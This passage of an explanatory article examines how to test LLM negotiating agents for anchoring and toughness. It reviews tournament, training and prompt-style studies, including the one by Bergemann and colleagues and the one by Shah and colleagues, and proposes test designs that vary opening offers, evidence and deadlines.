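Testing with fair openings reveals an anchored buyer as well as an overly tough one. If B's slope stays the same for openings below 110, B answers an opening of 80 with a bid of 45, compared with a bid of 80 for an opening of 150. The seller who opened fairly gets the lowest bid and may walk away.

A slope of zero is a mistake when openings are generous, because the buyer should lower its bid to match a low asking price. A buyer who bids 60 to a seller asking 50 has offered 10 more than it needed to. Some of the GPT-4 buyers in NegotiationArena made this kind of error when their limits were very high. A sensible buyer never bids above the asking price, so its bid falls when the opening is below what it planned to bid. For a buyer who plans to bid 60, openings of 50 and 110 would give a slope of at least 0.17 even without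 anchoring. Testers should therefore leave generous openings out of the slope and score them separately. With a real seller, a suspiciously low price is also a reason to ask what is wrong with the item.

For the evidence check, the tester can run each opening offer with and without the same proof. In the boat-motor example, a confirmed repair record raised the planned bid from 70 to about 83.

| Buyer | 110, no record | 150, no record | 110, record | 150, record |
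|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well calibrated | 70 | 70 | 83 | 83 |
| Ignores everything | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Uses evidence but anchored | 70 | 80 | 83 | 93 |

A buyer that ignores everything has a perfect slope of zero but still fails, because it will lose good motors to buyers that read the record. A further version, in which the seller claims to have replaced the gearbox but gives no proof, shows whether the agent can tell a claim from proof. The test should also include facts about the buyer's own situation. For example, if another supplier offers the same motor for 90, the buyer's limit should fall to 90 whatever this seller asks.

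An agent that never concedes easily passes tests with impossible deals, since it rarely buys anything. These tests are informative only alongside possible deals with narrow bargaining zones. A tester could set the seller's limit at 105 in some runs, just above the buyer's limit, and at 95 in others, just below it, then report how often the agent wrongly bought in the first set and wrongly left in the second. The opening offer should vary within each set, because an agent might respect its limit after an opening of 110 and break it after 150.

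### A tournament that rewarded ambitious openings

A tournament published by Bergemann and colleagues in April 2026 covers some of these cases. Five models released in 2025, all since superseded, played both buyer and seller against each other and against themselves. Each pairing negotiated over the same 600 products, and for 200 of them no price suited both sides. The seller always posted the first price. Both sides could look up the product's historical high and low prices, and their prompts recommended opening aggressively and conceding gradually.

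The table covers the 400 products where a deal was possible. Surplus shares are averages over completed deals.

| Model | Buyer's surplus share | Deals closed as buyer | Seller's surplus share | Deals closed as seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47% | 98% | 77% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 97% | 73% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35% | 94% | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 94% | 58% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 86% | 58% | 95% |

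As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its cost, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then conceded 55% of the remaining distance to its limit each round, the fastest rate of any seller. As a buyer, it conceded the most slowly, at 47%. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded the fastest as a buyer, at 67%, and had the lowest surplus share and deal rate.

Surprisingly, a buyer who concedes quickly loses more deals, possibly because it runs out of room. A buyer who starts at 60 with a limit of 100 and gives up 67% of the remaining distance each time is offering 98.6 after three concessions, and has almost nothing left to offer if the seller wants another. At 47%, it is offering 94.0. But fast concessions didn't hurt Gemini 2.5 Flash as a seller, and they accompanied o3's best results, so they aren't always bad. Where an agent starts matters too. With a cost of 50, a seller who opens at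 152 and concedes 55% of the remaining distance per round is asking 70.7 after two concessions, while one who opens at 100 and concedes 43% is asking 66.2.

Bergemann and colleagues praise "aggressive anchoring", by which they mean opening far from one's own limit. An agent could be very good at influencing the other side this way and still be easily influenced itself.

The tournament study's main measure of a buyer's aggressiveness, the fraction that the first bid cuts from the asking price, can confuse resistance with toughness. In the four-agent example, buyer B cuts 45% after an opening of 110 and 47% after 150, so it looks consistently aggressive even though its bid rose by 20. Buyer A never changes its bid, yet its score jumps from 45% to 60%. A second version in the study compares the bid with the buyer's own limit, and it correctly stays at 40% for A and falls from 40% to 20% for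 B. Even so, it would reveal susceptibility only if the openings had been set at random, and in the tournament the sellers chose them.

A rough comparison is still possible because every pairing had the same products and limits. As a buyer, o3 took about 51% of the surplus from the other four sellers and 32% from a copy of itself, the seller with the most extreme openings. Gemini 2.5 Flash took about 27% from those four sellers and 12% from o3. Although o3 was the tougher buyer, its share fell slightly more against the o3 seller, by 19 points compared with 16 for Gemini. The o3 seller differed from the others in more than its openings, so these drops don't measure susceptibility, but they are a reason to doubt that o3's toughness as a buyer came with resistance to extreme openings.

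The impossible deals show that firmness depends on the opponent. Buyers almost never broke their limits, but sellers did so more often, mostly against o3. With an o3 buyer, GPT-4.1 sold below its limit in 11.5% of these negotiations and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 9.5%, while o3 never did so against itself. A test with a gentler buyer would have missed most of these failures.

Bergemann and colleagues attribute the failures to o3's aggressive anchoring, but that explanation fits poorly with their own figures. Gemini 2.5 Pro cut the most from the asking price as a buyer, yet hardly any sellers broke their limits against it. As a buyer, o3 was more distinctive for how slowly it conceded.

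### What training changed

The same researchers trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, to bargain. The models first learned to imitate negotiations that DeepSeek-R1 had held with itself. They then bargained against GPT-4.1, and reinforcement learning adjusted them towards whatever earned a higher score. The researchers tested them against GPT-4.1 and against o3-mini, which neither model had faced in training.

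Imitation roughly doubled the share of the surplus in most cases. For the 8B buyer facing GPT-4.1, it rose from 22% to 41%, and reinforcement learning brought it back to 20%. Deal rates mostly fell after imitation and rose again after reinforcement learning. The 14B seller closed 97% of possible deals with GPT-4.1 before training, 49% after imitation and 99% after reinforcement learning. The exception was the 8B buyer, whose deal rate rose by 16 points after imitation. The untrained model had closed only 54%, so it may simply have learned how to negotiate.

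The 14B seller shows how toughness can lower earnings. Before training, it closed 97% of its negotiations and took 39% of the surplus in those deals, or about 38% per attempt. After imitation training, it closed only 49%. No group of sellers averaged more than 68% of the surplus after that training, so this seller can have earned at most about 34% per attempt.

The scoring rule explains much of the reversal. A profitable deal added the agent's share of the surplus to its score, while walking away and accepting a loss both added zero, so the agent could gain by closing a deal and lost nothing by closing a bad one. In negotiations with o3-mini where no price met both sides' limits, the 8B seller broke its limit 4% of the time before training, 0.25% after imitation and 6.5% after reinforcement learning. The 14B seller stayed at or below 0.25% throughout. Bergemann and colleagues suggest an explicit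 penalty for deals that break the agent's limit, which should make the agent firmer.

Imitation made most of the agents demand more, and reinforcement learning made them settle more readily. Neither result shows whether the agents became more resistant to anchoring, because nobody measured how far their bids moved with a random opening before and after each stage. The slope of bid against opening could have risen, fallen or stayed the same.

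Untrained buyers did much worse on cheap items than on expensive ones, by 15 to 25 points of surplus share, and imitation cut this gap to between 7 and 9 points. Bergemann and colleagues conclude that the models learned to scale their offers to an item's value. The easiest way for a buyer to do that, however, is to bid a fixed fraction of the asking price. The resulting consistency might look like resistance, but any seller can raise such a buyer's bids by asking for more. To find out whether the models were scaling to the item's value or to its asking price, a tester would have to change the asking price while keeping the item and its price history the same.

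### Rigid sellers who gave everything away

Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, compared how people and four small OpenAI models, including GPT-4o mini and o4-mini, negotiated over a house with an asking price of $240,000. The seller would take no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. Each model played 100 games against itself.

The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to each agent's offers, and report that all the model buyers "anchored" at $225,000, the bottom of the bargaining zone, while people's offers centred near $230,000. They describe the anchor both as the first offer and as the centre of the fitted curve. At least some of the figures must be centres, because in the conversations between people the buyers' anchor is $230,500 and the sellers' is $229,500, and buyers wouldn't normally open above what sellers ask.

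Six scenarios varied leverage by giving one or both sides a strong or weak alternative to the deal and little or much time pressure. Sellers in a weak position still opened near $235,000, and buyers in a strong position opened no differently from other buyers. When the prompt described the house and its neighbourhood, the median settlement in all six scenarios was $225,000 for GPT-4o mini and at least $233,800 for GPT-4.1 nano. These agents behaved like the buyer who ignores everything. Leverage is a good reason to change an offer, so failing to respond to it is not a sign of resistance.

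The background details affected GPT-4.1 mini more than leverage did. It settled between $230,000 and $233,800 when it had the details, and at $225,000 every time when it didn't. The details included nearby sale prices, so the higher settlements may reflect evidence, anchoring or both.

Shah and colleagues also measured what they call rigidity:

rigidity = 1 − (turns in the steep part of the curve / total turns)

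An agent scores 0.9 for rigidity if it makes all its concessions in one turn out of ten, and near zero if it concedes a little in every turn. When the agents could exchange only numbers, rigidity ranged from 0.04 for the GPT-4.1 mini buyer to 0.71 for the GPT-4o mini seller. When they could also converse, it ranged from 0.008 to 0.74.

Rigidity measures the timing of concessions, so an agent that holds its price for several turns and then concedes everything scores as highly as one that holds for several turns and then concedes a little. A high score therefore doesn't mean that an agent is tough. The most rigid seller, GPT-4o mini, did worst. It typically sold at $225,000, its own limit, and so gave up the entire surplus. The least rigid buyer, GPT-4.1 mini, typically paid $225,000 and kept the entire surplus.

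The main comparison doesn't measure resistance, since everyone in it saw the same asking price. A simple way to measure resistance would be to rerun the games with asking prices of $240,000 and $260,000 and tell both sides that a program had picked the figure. Four small models from 2024 and 2025 are not enough to support the researchers' further conclusion that better models don't negotiate better.

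### Telling an agent to be hard or warm

A principal can ask an agent to be tough, but that may not improve its results. Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, ran a competition in which people wrote prompts for negotiating agents, and held more than 180,000 negotiations between the agents. MIT Sloan reports that cold or ruthless agents tended to do worse, though many entrants had expected ruthless ones to win. According to Shah and colleagues' summary of the results, warm agents reached agreement more often and found more value when there were several terms to trade.

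Research on people suggests the opposite for haggling over a single price. In *Communicating with Warmth in Distributive Negotiations Is Surprisingly Counterproductive*, negotiators with a tough and firm style got better economic results than warm and friendly ones when the first offers were the same. The two styles differed mainly in politeness and length. So the benefit of warmth may depend on whether there is anything to trade besides price. Warmth may also hurt an agent less when the other side is a language model, though neither study tests that.

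An agent's tone and its price are separate choices. It can write "thank you, that's a lovely motor" and still bid 70. A tester who changes the tone in the prompt should check whether the average bid and the slope also changed. A model told to be warm might also bid higher, and one told to be ruthless might bid 30 lower after every opening, which would leave the slope unchanged and the model just as anchored.

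Instructions to be tough may not change much. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) had Claude agents trade books for the company's employees, and reran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions. The markets fell short mainly because the agents didn't know enough about what people wanted. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of the books agreed with its owner's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. An agent that knows so little about its owner's preferences can't tell which demands are worth being tough about.

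### What toughness protects and what it costs

Toughness gives some protection against anchoring. Buyer B is anchored, but its highest bid in the example is 80, which is lower than any of C's offers. A principal who can't fix an agent's slope can at least lower its starting point. A tough agent can also come out ahead despite losing deals. In the tournament, Gemini 2.5 Pro closed the fewest deals of any seller but still took 67% of the surplus per attempt, counting failures as zero. GPT-4.1 closed more deals and took 55%.

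That protection works only while the other side keeps negotiating. When people negotiate with each other, ambitious opening offers lead to more impasses, and the 14B seller lost more from failed deals than it gained from higher prices. One-on-one tests may understate this loss because the other side has nobody else to deal with.

de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026), in *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, tested this in a simulated freight market where several carriers bargained with several shippers at once. After the bargaining, a matching step paired them up, with shippers preferring the cheapest carrier, so a carrier could agree a good price and still lose the job to a rival. One program had learned to negotiate only in isolated pairs. As a carrier, it beat all eight rivals when carriers were scarce. When shippers were scarce, its share of negotiations that ended in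 a job fell from 62% to 16%. A version trained against rivals kept its share above 91% in every condition but often earned less than its competitors, partly because of a mismatch between its training data and the data it received in the tournament. These programs were not language models, and toughness may not be the whole reason for the collapse, but a buyer's agent that looks admirably firm against one seller should face the same test.

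The better argument for yielding to a high opening is that the buyer may run out of rounds before the seller comes down far enough. When the earlier program that never bid above 88 faced an opening of 150, the seller was still asking 102.8 at the fifth bid and would have accepted anything above 96.2. For a buyer with a limit of 100, bidding 97 would have closed the sale and earned 3, while repeating 88 for two more rounds would have earned 12. Bidding 97 is right if the fifth round is the last, though the same bid would have wasted money after an opening of 110.

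Even with random openings, a buyer's later bids may reasonably depend on the opening, because the opening affects where the seller's price will be when time runs out. That doesn't justify a change in a first bid made with many rounds to go, or in what the buyer thinks the item is worth. A tester can separate the effect of the deadline from anchoring by giving the buyer five rounds in some runs and ten in others. If the buyer offers extra money after a high opening only in the five-round runs, it was responding to the deadline. If it offers just as much extra in the ten-round runs, anchoring is the more likely explanation.
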